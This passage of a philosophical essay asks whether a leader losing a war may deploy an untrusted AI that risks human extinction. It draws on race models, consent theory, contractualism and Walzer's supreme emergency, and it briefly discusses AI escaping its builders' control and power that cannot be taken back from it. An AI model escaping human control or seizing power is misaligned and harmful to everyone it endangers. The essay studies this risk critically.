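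The cancellation also requires both sides' systems to be equally safe. If a side thinks its own AI is safer than the rival's, a larger D pushes it towards deploying to stop the rival from doing so. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and says heads of AI companies have used it to justify their part in the race. In the example, a side that thinks its own AI is 80% safe and the rival's is 75% safe would deploy even for a worthless prize. The same calculation can support restraint when the rival's AI is safer. If A's leader has a stolen system that is 80% safe, and B's would be 95% safe, the lowest prize worth deploying for is 20, even if B is certain to deploy. A leader who has skipped most of the testing ought to expect the rival's system to be safer, though few people in that position may admit it.

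### When a large loss supports restraint

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Tan's in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries choose at the same time whether to develop a powerful AI at a normal pace or to accelerate, and exactly one will get it first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss D, which represents the risks of haste.

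Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of being first. Let D be the expected loss to each country from the added risk if either accelerates. If both go slowly, each expects 60. If one accelerates alone, it expects 84 − D and its cautious rival expects 36 − D. If both accelerate, each expects 60 − D.

When D is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both went slowly. When D is 30, accelerating against a cautious rival brings only 54, so a country that trusts the other to go slowly will also go slowly. In general, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once D exceeds the extra chance of winning from accelerating alone (here 0.3) times the difference between the winner's and loser's payoffs (here 80).

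Mutual acceleration also remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to accelerate compares 60 − D with 36 − D, and D cancels, as in Tan's model. In both models, then, a country does better to accelerate if its rival is sure to do so. The disagreement is over whether a country should be sure of that. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas once it is under way a rival's acceleration is the default. That may be true of some races, but it is an assumption about the rival that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

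Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states would race for superintelligence only if they believed others would. They point out that an AI strong enough to overpower any military would also threaten the survival of the state that built it if it escaped control. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk of catastrophe must be for a pause to be stable, assuming each side trusts the other to keep it. A 10% risk is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

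These numbers rest on the assumption that nothing happens if neither side builds the AI, but A's leader would then be defeated. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and defeat is as bad as winning is good. If building the AI is sure to bring victory unless it causes a catastrophe, A's leader will accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 20%, twice the essay's figure. If defeat is five times as bad as winning is good, the limit rises to 60%. A promise of restraint from B doesn't change this, because B's ordinary army can defeat A without AI.

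*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a case much like this. Two states can each pause or race, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. In most of the paper's scenarios, both states make the same choice. In "Subversion", the state that is ahead pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win without taking the risk, while the state that is behind races for a small chance of overtaking. The paper is about great powers competing over superintelligence, but this scenario fits A and B better than a race between equals does. It also suggests that r, the chance that B would deploy an untrusted AI if A didn't, may be low, in which case the size of the catastrophe hardly cancels out.

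Being behind isn't enough to make a state reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a state too far behind to win even by cutting corners doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. The dangerous state is close enough to have a chance of winning and hostile enough to dread the other side's victory. A losing army with a poor AI may therefore threaten outsiders less than one with a good AI.

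Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can sometimes increase the total risk. A leader who tolerates a 10% chance of catastrophe will refuse a system with a 15% chance, so nobody is exposed to its risk. If engineers reduce the chance to 8%, the leader accepts, and everyone now faces an 8% risk. In the model, once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always help.

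### When the mistake is an honest one

In all of these models, the problem comes from what each side wants, but a different problem can arise among people who all want what is best for everybody. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take some step alone. Each member estimates how good the step would be for everyone and takes it if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, and the member with the most optimistic one in effect decides for the group.

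Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with 20 it is about 97%. The risk grows with the number of people who have the power to act, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

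In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that the danger of a German bomb was greater than the danger of speaking, and he told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later believed he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues, who use the case as an example, think it may be too early to say whether he was wrong to speak.

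The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more people become able to act, whereas in Polborn's model extra rivals reduce the risk as long as π is no higher than 1. Well-meaning people can reduce the curse by comparing their evidence or considering why everyone else has declined to act. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four people should act only if they estimate the action's value to be at least 1, while a person deciding alone could act on any estimate above 0. These remedies would not stop a leader who has estimated the risk correctly and is willing to impose it.

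A's leader may have both problems at once. Suppose A is one of ten governments with a similar AI, and the other nine have refused to let it run a war. Their refusals are some evidence that A's leader underestimates the risk. But they are weaker evidence than nine refusals would normally be, because the other nine may not have been losing a war, and a desperate leader can easily explain their caution that way.

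## Whether anyone can consent to the gamble for others

A leader who judges the risk correctly and gambles anyway may still wrong the people exposed to it, even if the AI turns out to be loyal and nobody dies. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes a similar complaint against AI companies. He imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives towards a bridge that has started to open. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas the head of an AI company has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

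A's leader has more at stake than five minutes, so a closer comparison would be a taxi driver fleeing a killer. The driver has an excellent reason to jump, but the passengers may still object, especially if the killer is not after them.

The argument from consent runs as follows:

1. Putting people at serious risk requires a justification that each of them could accept.
2. Outsiders gain little or nothing from A's victory, so its benefits don't justify the risk to them.
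3. Nobody asked them, so their consent doesn't justify it either.
4. The gamble therefore wrongs them, even if no harm follows.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

The demand for a justification that everyone could accept looks too strict at first, because ordinary life is full of risks that nobody agreed to. Anyone who drives to work slightly endangers pedestrians without their consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson raised this problem for attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else's, but a town can't build a dam for only some of its residents. Häggström reports Hansson's conclusion that giving every affected person a veto would in effect forbid any project that affects many people. Hansson thought anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it gives people no right to opt out.

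One answer is to exempt small risks. Häggström wouldn't object to a driving manoeuvre with one chance in 10³⁰ of a fatal crash, but he finds it hard to say where acceptable risks end. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson's own is 2%, partly because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't state his, but he notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths in expectation. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately, since the risks add up. Risks taken by desperate leaders add up too, so if 35 of them each took an independent 2% risk, a catastrophe would be more likely than not.

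The small size of the risk can't be the whole answer, because road traffic kills more than a million people a year and most of us still think that careful drivers wrong nobody. The legal scholar George Fletcher offered a better explanation in 1972. He argued that people who injure others should pay when the risk they created was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks their victims created for them. Two pilots whose planes collide in mid-air have exposed each other to much the same danger, but a pilot who crashes into a house has exposed the family inside to a danger they never created for the pilot. Fletcher was writing about who should pay for accidents, but his idea also helps explain why we accept one another's driving.

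In a 2003 paper, Hansson proposed a related view, that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic can pass this test even for people who don't drive, because ambulances and food deliveries use the roads too. A's gamble would fail it for citizens of neutral C, because no system in which desperate leaders gamble with everyone's lives leaves them better off, and they impose no comparable risk on A.

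A's leader has a reply if C is home to a large AI company. C's government may have let that company build systems that endanger A's people without asking them, which is Häggström's complaint. The risks would then be partly reciprocal. But that would excuse A only for imposing a risk of about the same size, and most neutral countries don't build advanced AI.

### Paying people for the risk

Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) when society should prohibit a dangerous activity and when it should allow the activity if those responsible compensate the victims. If a quarry owner pays for every window the blasting breaks, and the payment leaves the neighbours no worse off, it isn't clear what they have left to complain about.

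Nozick thought compensation had limits, because some injuries are too great for any payment to make up for, and because permitting serious harms in return for payment would frighten many people who never get hurt. Extinction is the extreme case of the first problem: nobody would be left to pay or be paid, and if it doesn't happen, there are no deaths to compensate.

The leader might instead pay everybody beforehand for bearing the risk. People do accept danger for money, as when they take risky jobs for higher wages. Suppose each person on Earth would accept a 1% chance of death for $10,000, a very low price by the standards of rich countries. Paying all 8.2 billion of them would cost $82 trillion, well over half of what the world economy produces in a year. That sum leaves out what people would want for the risk to their children. Some people would refuse any price, and paying them anyway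 wouldn't mean they had consented.

Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to the person they restrain. If others forbid an epileptic to drive for the sake of their own safety, they should compensate the epileptic for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. But Nozick limited this to activities that are common and important in people's lives, and excluded playing Russian roulette on others. The gamble is much closer to Russian roulette. C might still be wise to offer A's leader something for declining it, but wouldn't owe it on Nozick's principle.

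### Weighing one person's complaint against another's

The claim that outsiders gain little from A's victory is plausible for most of the world, but not for everyone, since B might attack C next. Suppose B has a 5% chance of attacking C if A loses, and the attack would kill 1% of C's people. If the gamble gives A a 10% chance of winning, it lowers each C citizen's risk of dying in such an attack by one in 20,000, or 0.005%. A C citizen who cared only about surviving would then accept at most a 0.005% chance of catastrophe.

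A's own civilians, who are outsiders too, might gain much more. A theory of justification therefore has to compare what they could gain with what C's citizens could lose. Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In its usual form, the theory compares individuals' objections one by one without adding them together, so a million headaches can't outweigh one death, because nobody with a headache has as serious an objection as the person who would die.

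Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick defends the ex ante view, on which a choice is judged by each person's prospects before anyone acts. The second vaccine is better by this standard because it offers every child a better prospect.

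The ex post view considers the complaints of those who end up harmed. Choosing the second vaccine will almost certainly kill about 1,000 children, each of whom has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a policy will harm somebody, that person's complaint should have its full weight even if we don't yet know who it is. Critics of the ex ante view add that it seems to reward ignorance. If a blood test could reveal which children would die, the second vaccine would become much harder to justify, so officials who wanted to use it would have a reason not to test. Ex post contractualists, however, have trouble justifying road traffic or air travel, since allowing either will almost certainly kill somebody.

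Now suppose that A has 20 million people and that B will massacre half of them if A loses, but nobody knows which half. The gamble has a 10% chance of bringing victory and a 2% chance of causing extinction. Without it, each citizen of A has a 50% chance of being killed. With it, the chance is 46%, which is the 2% risk of extinction plus half of the 88% chance of ordinary defeat. Each citizen of C, who was safe before, now has a 2% chance of death. On the ex ante view, refusing the gamble lowers each A citizen's chance of survival by four percentage points, while accepting it lowers each C citizen's by two. A citizen of A therefore has a stronger complaint than a citizen of C when the two are compared individually.

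The ex post view makes A's case even stronger. If A loses, ten million people will certainly die, and each would have had a 10% chance of rescue. If we discount C's complaint by the chance that anyone in C is harmed, it stays at 2%, because extinction kills either everyone in C or nobody. The chance that somebody dies is therefore the same as each person's chance of dying, whereas in most examples spreading a risk across many people makes it nearly certain that somebody dies.

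Both views allow far more risk than the earlier limit, which came from adding up expected deaths:

| How to weigh the complaints | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| One person against another, by their prospects beforehand (ex ante) | 3.3% |
| One person against another, by who ends up harmed (ex post) | 10% |
| All expected deaths added together | 0.012%, or 1 in 8,200 |

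At the ex ante limit of 3.3%, the gamble is expected to save one million lives and end about 270 million. A leader who is certain to be executed after a defeat has the same 10% chance of rescue as a citizen who is certain to be massacred. If we compare people only one to one, the leader's claim is stronger than any single outsider's whenever the risk of extinction is below 10%, even if nobody else in A is in danger.

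The ex post view also has the strange result of forbidding a gamble that would almost certainly kill 80 people while permitting one with a 9% chance of extinction. Suppose the AI is almost certain to attack C's power grid and kill 80 of C's eight million people. Each person's prior risk is one in 100,000, so on the ex ante view each has only a very weak complaint. On the ex post view, somebody in C will almost certainly die, and that person's complaint is enough to forbid the gamble.

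There are two ways to repair this reasoning. One is to hold that creating a danger is harder to justify than failing to remove one. B already threatens A's citizens, whereas C's citizens are safe until A's leader endangers them. Most people think it is wrong to escape a murderer by grabbing a passer-by as a shield. They are more forgiving of a parent who slightly endangers pedestrians while speeding to hospital with a dying child, so this principle doesn't exclude every risk. They would be less forgiving if each pedestrian had a 2% chance of being killed.

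The other repair is to let the number of people affected count. Frick accepts that contractualism covers only part of morality and that other considerations, including the overall good an act would do, can outweigh it. This gives C a powerful objection to the gamble, but the objection no longer rests only on what can be justified to each person separately. Anyone who wants to condemn the gamble on contractualist grounds alone has to rely heavily on the difference between creating a danger and leaving one in place.

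### What would count as consent

Consent could make these comparisons unnecessary, because people may accept risks that nobody else has a right to impose on them. The plainest kind is actual consent, which a patient gives after a doctor has explained the operation. C's citizens haven't given it, and A's leader has a military reason not to ask them, since asking would warn B. People who don't exist yet can't be asked. Consent from C's citizens wouldn't be worthless just because nobody could tell them how large the risk is. Volunteers in the first trial of a new drug can validly consent to risks that no one can measure, as long as the doctors are honest about this and the volunteers are free to leave.

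Tacit consent is agreement shown by conduct rather than words. John Locke thought that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that we might as well say that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Citizens of A might be able to leave A, but neither they nor citizens of C could escape the danger by moving elsewhere on Earth.

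Surgeons rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient who would almost certainly agree. That seems right when the patient can't answer and the operation is for their own good. But C's citizens can answer, and most would presumably say no. Ronald Dworkin objected more generally that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, even a weak one. The fact that people would agree to an act may show that it is reasonable, but not that they have given up any right.

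A more promising version is to ask what rule people would accept if they didn't know which country they would live in. On the same figures, somebody with an equal chance of being anyone on Earth has about one chance in 820 of being among the ten million people B will massacre. A 10% chance of rescue therefore raises this person's chance of survival by about 0.012 percentage points, which is the same limit that comes from adding up all the deaths. Countries could in principle agree on such a rule in peacetime, when none of them knew which would later be desperate. No such agreement exists, and a leader who invented one after the war had turned bad would already know that their own country was the desperate one.

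A's citizens would disagree about the gamble, and some would refuse to risk the rest of the world for a four-point improvement in their own chances. The leader can't find out how many would refuse by imagining their answers.

### Who could speak for A, and who for C

In practice, nations delegate major decisions rather than asking every citizen. Voters authorise the leader they elect to make choices they haven't foreseen, including in war, so an elected leader of A could claim some authority to risk its citizens' lives. But voters who chose a government to run schools and defend the border probably didn't mean to let it risk human extinction, especially if the AI didn't exist at the time of the election.

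The leader's personal stake further weakens any claim to consent for others. We normally expect an agent with a conflict of interest to disclose it and let someone else decide. A leader who would be executed after a defeat, while most citizens would go back to work, has a severe conflict of interest.

A wartime cabinet might have a better claim to decide for the country than a leader acting alone. In May 1940, with France collapsing, Britain's five-member war cabinet argued for several days over whether to explore peace terms through Italy. Voters had last elected a Parliament in 1935, but Winston Churchill had brought two leaders of the opposition Labour Party into the cabinet, so it represented far more of the public than his own party did. A similar cabinet in A would have the same advantage over a lone leader, but the advantage would shrink if every minister expected to be hanged with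 the leader, or if those who didn't had already been dismissed.

An unelected leader has the weakest claim to consent on the people's behalf. Such a leader might still try to act in their interest, as a guardian does for a child, but nobody appointed the leader to that role or can remove them from it. If the people of A really do face a massacre, the leader could argue that the emergency overrides other people's rights, but that would not show that anyone consented.

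None of these leaders could consent for C. Even if every adult in A voted for the gamble, they would give up only their own protections, because people can't delegate a permission they don't have. A homeowner can let a friend light fireworks in the living room, but can't give permission on behalf of the family next door, and neither can the rest of the street.

C's own government could perhaps agree for C. But A would need similar agreement from nearly 200 governments, some of which have no better claim to represent their people than a dictator in A. If one refusal were enough to stop the gamble, this would be Hansson's universal veto again, held by states instead of individuals. That seems much less troubling here than for dams, because a ban on gambling with human extinction wouldn't halt ordinary life.

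Häggström looks for a standard between a veto and no consent. He accepts that the medical model doesn't fit projects on this scale, but he thinks AI companies still need collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Such elections might give a country's AI policy authority at home, but they wouldn't help A's leader, who has a few weeks left and needs permission from people who don't vote in A.

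A global body could in theory consent on others' behalf. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke in 2016 of letting large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, according to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, but the company has never set one up.

### What the public has been asked

The best-known demand for public consent came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of AI, launched its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". Early signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson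 and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories at more than 50,000.

Public buy-in is a lower standard than the consent of every person, so it doesn't give everyone a veto. The statement requires it in addition to the safety condition, so a popular system that nobody could control would stay banned. A's system might not fall under the ban, since winning a regional war may not take superintelligence, but the leader would have met neither condition.

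The institute released an American poll at the same time, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the existing, unregulated pace of development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because somebody who doesn't support unregulated development may want fast development with rules, or have no opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a finding closer to A's case, that about two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards.

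More recent American polls show similar results. An AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also found that eight in ten want humans to keep control of AI. People can want that without wanting AI to go away, and the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) was that Americans want to slow development without stopping it. Truthdig's prediction that a public vote would probably end the development of ever more powerful AI goes well beyond this evidence.

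People in many other countries feel better about AI. Gallup found more adults with positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). In 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Pew Research Center (2025) found more concern in its survey of 25 countries. IT-Online reported that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because they covered different countries and asked different questions. A person can also like using a chatbot and still worry about where the technology is heading.

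Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, in which Americans and Britons were more negative about AI than continental Europeans. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* covers a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

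None of these pollsters asked whether a country losing a war may risk everyone's life on an AI that it can't trust. Some of the most relevant international answers are from October 2023, when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* covered nine rich countries. The share of people who agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI for safety ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. These people would probably object to the gamble, but that is an inference from questions about peacetime, and people in a country facing a massacre might answer differently.

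A poll in favour of the gamble wouldn't establish consent either. If 70% of C's citizens said they would accept the risk, the other 30% would still not have agreed to it, and the 70% would have expressed an opinion without authorising anyone to act on it.

### If nothing goes wrong

Suppose the AI is loyal, A wins, and C's citizens never learn that they were in danger. Philosophers disagree about whether the leader has wronged them. Stephen Perry has argued that being put at risk isn't in itself a harm. C's citizens are as healthy and rich as they would have been otherwise, and the risk caused them no worry.

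John Oberdiek replies in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk can take something from people even if it never injures them. Someone who hides traps in a field where others walk has removed some of their safe paths, even if no one steps on a trap. The gamble would similarly have removed every future in which C's citizens were safe from A's AI. This loss may be slight, since they lived through the war just as they would have without the gamble, but a person can wrong someone without harming them. A burglar who looks around an empty house and takes nothing has still wronged the owner, and a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone was still wrong to drive.

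The drunk driver may have wronged everyone on the road, or may have been reckless without wronging any particular person. The difference matters more for the gamble, because when a drunk driver kills somebody, relatives and a court remain to hold the driver responsible. If A's leader could wrong outsiders only by actually causing an extinction, nobody could ever complain, because the wrong would not exist until everyone who could complain was dead.

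## Whether a nation facing destruction may risk all of humanity

A leader who can't claim anyone's consent can still appeal to an emergency. The best-known version of this defence is in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), where the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that a threat can be so near and so terrible that it overrides the rights of innocent people. He called this a supreme emergency, a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. His main example was Britain after the fall of France in 1940, when bombing German cities seemed the only way left to hurt Nazi Germany.

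If Britain could justifiably kill innocent Germans to save itself, perhaps A's leader could put innocent people in C at risk to save A. But Walzer's conditions are strict, and he thought most leaders who claimed necessity failed to meet them.

### Belgium and Norway

Walzer thought a leader could override the rights of the innocent only if the danger was imminent and exceptionally horrifying, as a Nazi victory would have been, and nothing else was likely to work. A massacre that might happen in ten years leaves time to look for other ways to prevent it, and losing a province next week isn't terrible enough. The rights remain in full force even when a leader is right to override them, so Walzer thought the leader would still be guilty of a crime.

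In August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament that German troops had entered neutral Belgium. He admitted that this broke international law, but pleaded necessity and promised to repair the wrong after the war. Walzer argued that Germany did not have to invade Belgium to avoid defeat, and did not have to avoid defeat at all costs. Going through Belgium offered a faster victory over France, but Germany had other ways to defend its territory. It stood to lose Alsace-Lorraine and some African colonies, not its existence.

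Norway was a harder case. In the winter of 1939 German ships were carrying Swedish iron ore home from the Norwegian port of Narvik through Norway's neutral waters, out of reach of the British navy. Churchill, who was then in charge of the navy, wanted to mine the route. He argued that small nations shouldn't tie Britain's hands while it fought for their freedom. Walzer agreed that somebody had to defeat Nazism, but he didn't think the justice of Britain's cause reduced the rights of Norwegians, who had done nothing to lose them. They were entitled to judge the German threat for themselves, even if they judged it badly.

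Mining the route wasn't necessary either, because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and Britain was hoping for a quick success, not trying to escape defeat. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, whose agents had followed months of Allied planning, invaded Norway the next day. It occupied the country for five years and kept its supply of ore.

C's citizens are in much the same position as the Norwegians. A's leader may sincerely believe that B threatens the whole region and that C ought to share the danger of stopping it. On Walzer's view, C is entitled to disagree. The leader can claim only that the disaster facing A is great enough to override C's rights, not that those rights have become weaker.

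Walzer also thought that Britain's emergency had ended by the middle of 1942, once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war. The bombing continued until 1945, and most of the German civilians it killed died after the emergency was over. Britain could have recalled its bombers at any time, but A's leader might be unable to take power back from the AI once the danger had passed.

### Why a state, and who decides

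Most people think you may not kill an innocent bystander to save your own life. Walzer agreed, but admitted he wasn't sure why a political community should be allowed to do what a person may not. He doubted that the reason was that a nation contains more people than its leaders would need to sacrifice, because that would give large nations more rights than small ones. He suggested instead that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are massacred or enslaved is unbearable. He added that leaders may give up their own lives for morality, but not the lives of their fellow citizens.

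This reasoning is much better at defending peoples than states. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992, and its citizens woke up the next morning in two new countries. Losing independence to a conqueror is far worse than that, but it is still very different from a massacre, and Walzer's argument covers both the survival and the freedom of a community. It is most convincing when defeat would mean mass killing or enslavement. (The World Court had trouble with a similar question about state survival and nuclear weapons.)

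Some philosophers reject the exemption altogether. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, distinguishes those who think the protection of civilians is absolute from those who would override it in extreme cases. A's leader might claim to satisfy even the absolute rule, because the leader doesn't aim at anyone in C. Just war theory has traditionally been more lenient toward deaths that an attacker foresees but doesn't intend than toward deliberate killing, as long as the unintended deaths aren't out of proportion to the good the attack does.

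That reply doesn't help the leader much. In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu argues that Walzer was wrong to limit supreme emergency to intentional killing, because anyone with moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocent people is already in a supreme emergency. A possible extinction would also have to be proportionate to what A stood to gain.

Another worry is that the people who want to invoke an emergency are the ones who decide whether it exists. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replied that leaders say their backs are to the wall whenever they are losing, though defeat can mean anything from a small loss of territory to the murder of millions.

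The exemption may also be open to more people than Walzer wanted. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, considers whether our enemies could use it too. Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, argues that it would justify terrorism against innocent people. If so, armed groups without a state could invoke it as well as governments, and more people might think themselves entitled to take the gamble.

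Walzer's defenders can reply that people abuse every moral exception, and that we still allow self-defence even though murderers lie about it. Walzer also expected leaders to study the case closely, take the best advice available and look for alternatives. These demands are sensible, but after an extinction no court could examine a leader's claim and punish a lie, as courts can with self-defence.

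### Whose destruction?

A leader's own ruin falls far short of a supreme emergency. If A's leader faces execution while most citizens will go back to work under a new government, the leader is one person trying to escape death by endangering bystanders. Leaders in this position will naturally describe their own danger as a threat to the nation, and may believe it.

If the danger is to the nation, it matters who started the war. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists Walzer's conditions as including being the victim of aggression, imminent defeat and catastrophic consequences. So if A attacked B, A cannot use the danger to justify the risk. This seems harsh on A's children, who attacked nobody and might die in a massacre anyway. German civilians in the east had good reason to fear the Soviet army in early 1945, but few of us would say that this entitled Hitler to endanger neutral Sweden.

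One reason is that an aggressor can often end the emergency by surrendering. Walzer made a related point about Hiroshima. American leaders defended the atomic bombs as a way to avoid the slaughter of an invasion, but they would have ordered that invasion themselves, because they insisted on unconditional surrender. Walzer thought they owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation first. Similarly, if B would spare A's people in return for the leader's surrender, the leader doesn't need the AI to save them. An aggressor's citizens still have a claim to be rescued, but their leader has to try the least dangerous way of rescuing them, even if the leader is then put on trial.

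Even if A is innocent and its people really do face destruction, Walzer's argument doesn't easily extend to risking all of humanity to save one nation. When he tried to explain why a nation might have special rights, he imagined it violating the rights of a "determinate but smaller number of people". The gamble endangers a far larger number. He also described the British bombing as a limited crime committed in the hope of preventing an immeasurable evil. A's leader would be risking an immeasurable evil to prevent a smaller one.

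Walzer valued political communities because their members share a way of life and pass it on to their children. Extinction would end every such community, including A. If we count nations instead of people, and weigh all 193 members of the United Nations equally, an AI with a 10% chance of saving A from otherwise certain destruction saves a tenth of a nation on average. The expected loss is greater than this once the chance of extinction exceeds about one in 1,920, because the other 192 nations would die too. This threshold is higher than the one from counting lives, but still far below the risks that a desperate leader might accept.

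### The strongest cases for gambling

A leader's gamble is most sympathetic when their people face genocide. Suppose B intends to kill all 20 million people in A, not just half of them, and the AI again offers a 10% chance of stopping it. The limit on extinction risk, based on expected deaths, then doubles to one in 4,100. If the AI were 90% likely to win, the limit would rise to about one in 460.

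To justify a 2% risk of extinction for a 10% chance of victory, the leader would have to count each life in A as equal to about 82 lives elsewhere. Governments often favour their own citizens by more than that when deciding whom to help, as the foreign aid figures suggest. A mother may likewise feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not take the stranger's food, let alone poison it. The case from genocide therefore depends on either a very small risk or a right to endanger foreigners for the sake of compatriots. Such a right is much harder to defend than a right to help compatriots first.

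A could also accept all this but argue that the risk is tiny. If q were one in a billion, the expected deaths would be about eight, and almost any nation facing a massacre could reasonably accept that. But it is hard to know that q is so small. Suppose A's scientists calculate a risk of one in a million and are 99% sure that their reasoning is sound, which would be remarkable when nobody can vouch for the AI. If their reasoning is unsound, they think the risk could be 5%. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, nearly all of it from the chance that they have made a mistake. That is twice the limit for a genocide of 20 million people.

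The last defence is that B's victory might be worse than extinction. If B ruled the world forever, and monstrously enough, refusing the gamble could be the greater risk to humanity. This is the only defence that lets A's leader claim to act for C as well as for A.

The earlier rule for a selfish leader also applies here if the values represent how good the future is for everybody. Let a free future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let d be the average value of the future after A's defeat. With a 10% chance of victory, the highest acceptable risk is again 0.1 × (1 − d)/d. If defeat has a 10% chance of leading to a permanent world tyranny as bad as extinction, and otherwise leaves the world free, then d is 0.9 and the limit is about 1.1%.

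| Chance that defeat leads to permanent world tyranny | Limit if tyranny is worth 0.5 | Limit if tyranny is worth 0 | Limit if tyranny is worth −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 0.53% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 10% | No limit |

The risks in this table depend mostly on the chance of permanent tyranny. Even if the tyranny is as much worse than extinction as a free future is better than extinction (the last column), a 1% chance of it justifies a risk of only 0.2%. Most wars, including most that end in atrocities, have almost no chance of making the winner ruler of the world.

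Past tyrannies haven't been permanent. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union about 70, and many people who suffered under them lived to see them fall. That is the best reason to prefer conquest to extinction. AI could weaken it, because a ruler with loyal AI soldiers and police wouldn't have to worry about human ones changing sides. So someone who fears permanent tyranny has a better argument today than in 1940, at least if B has, or will soon have, an AI it can trust.

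But A's leader must also assume that A would use its victory better. If A's leader, holding the AI that had just won the war, were as likely as B to become a permanent tyrant, victory would be no better than defeat and wouldn't justify any risk. Calling life under B "worse than extinction" is also a judgment about other people's lives. Most prisoners in the Soviet labour camps wanted to survive them. C's citizens might well prefer life under B to a risk of extinction, and A's leader would be overruling them about whether their own lives would be worth living.

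### Setting fire to the air

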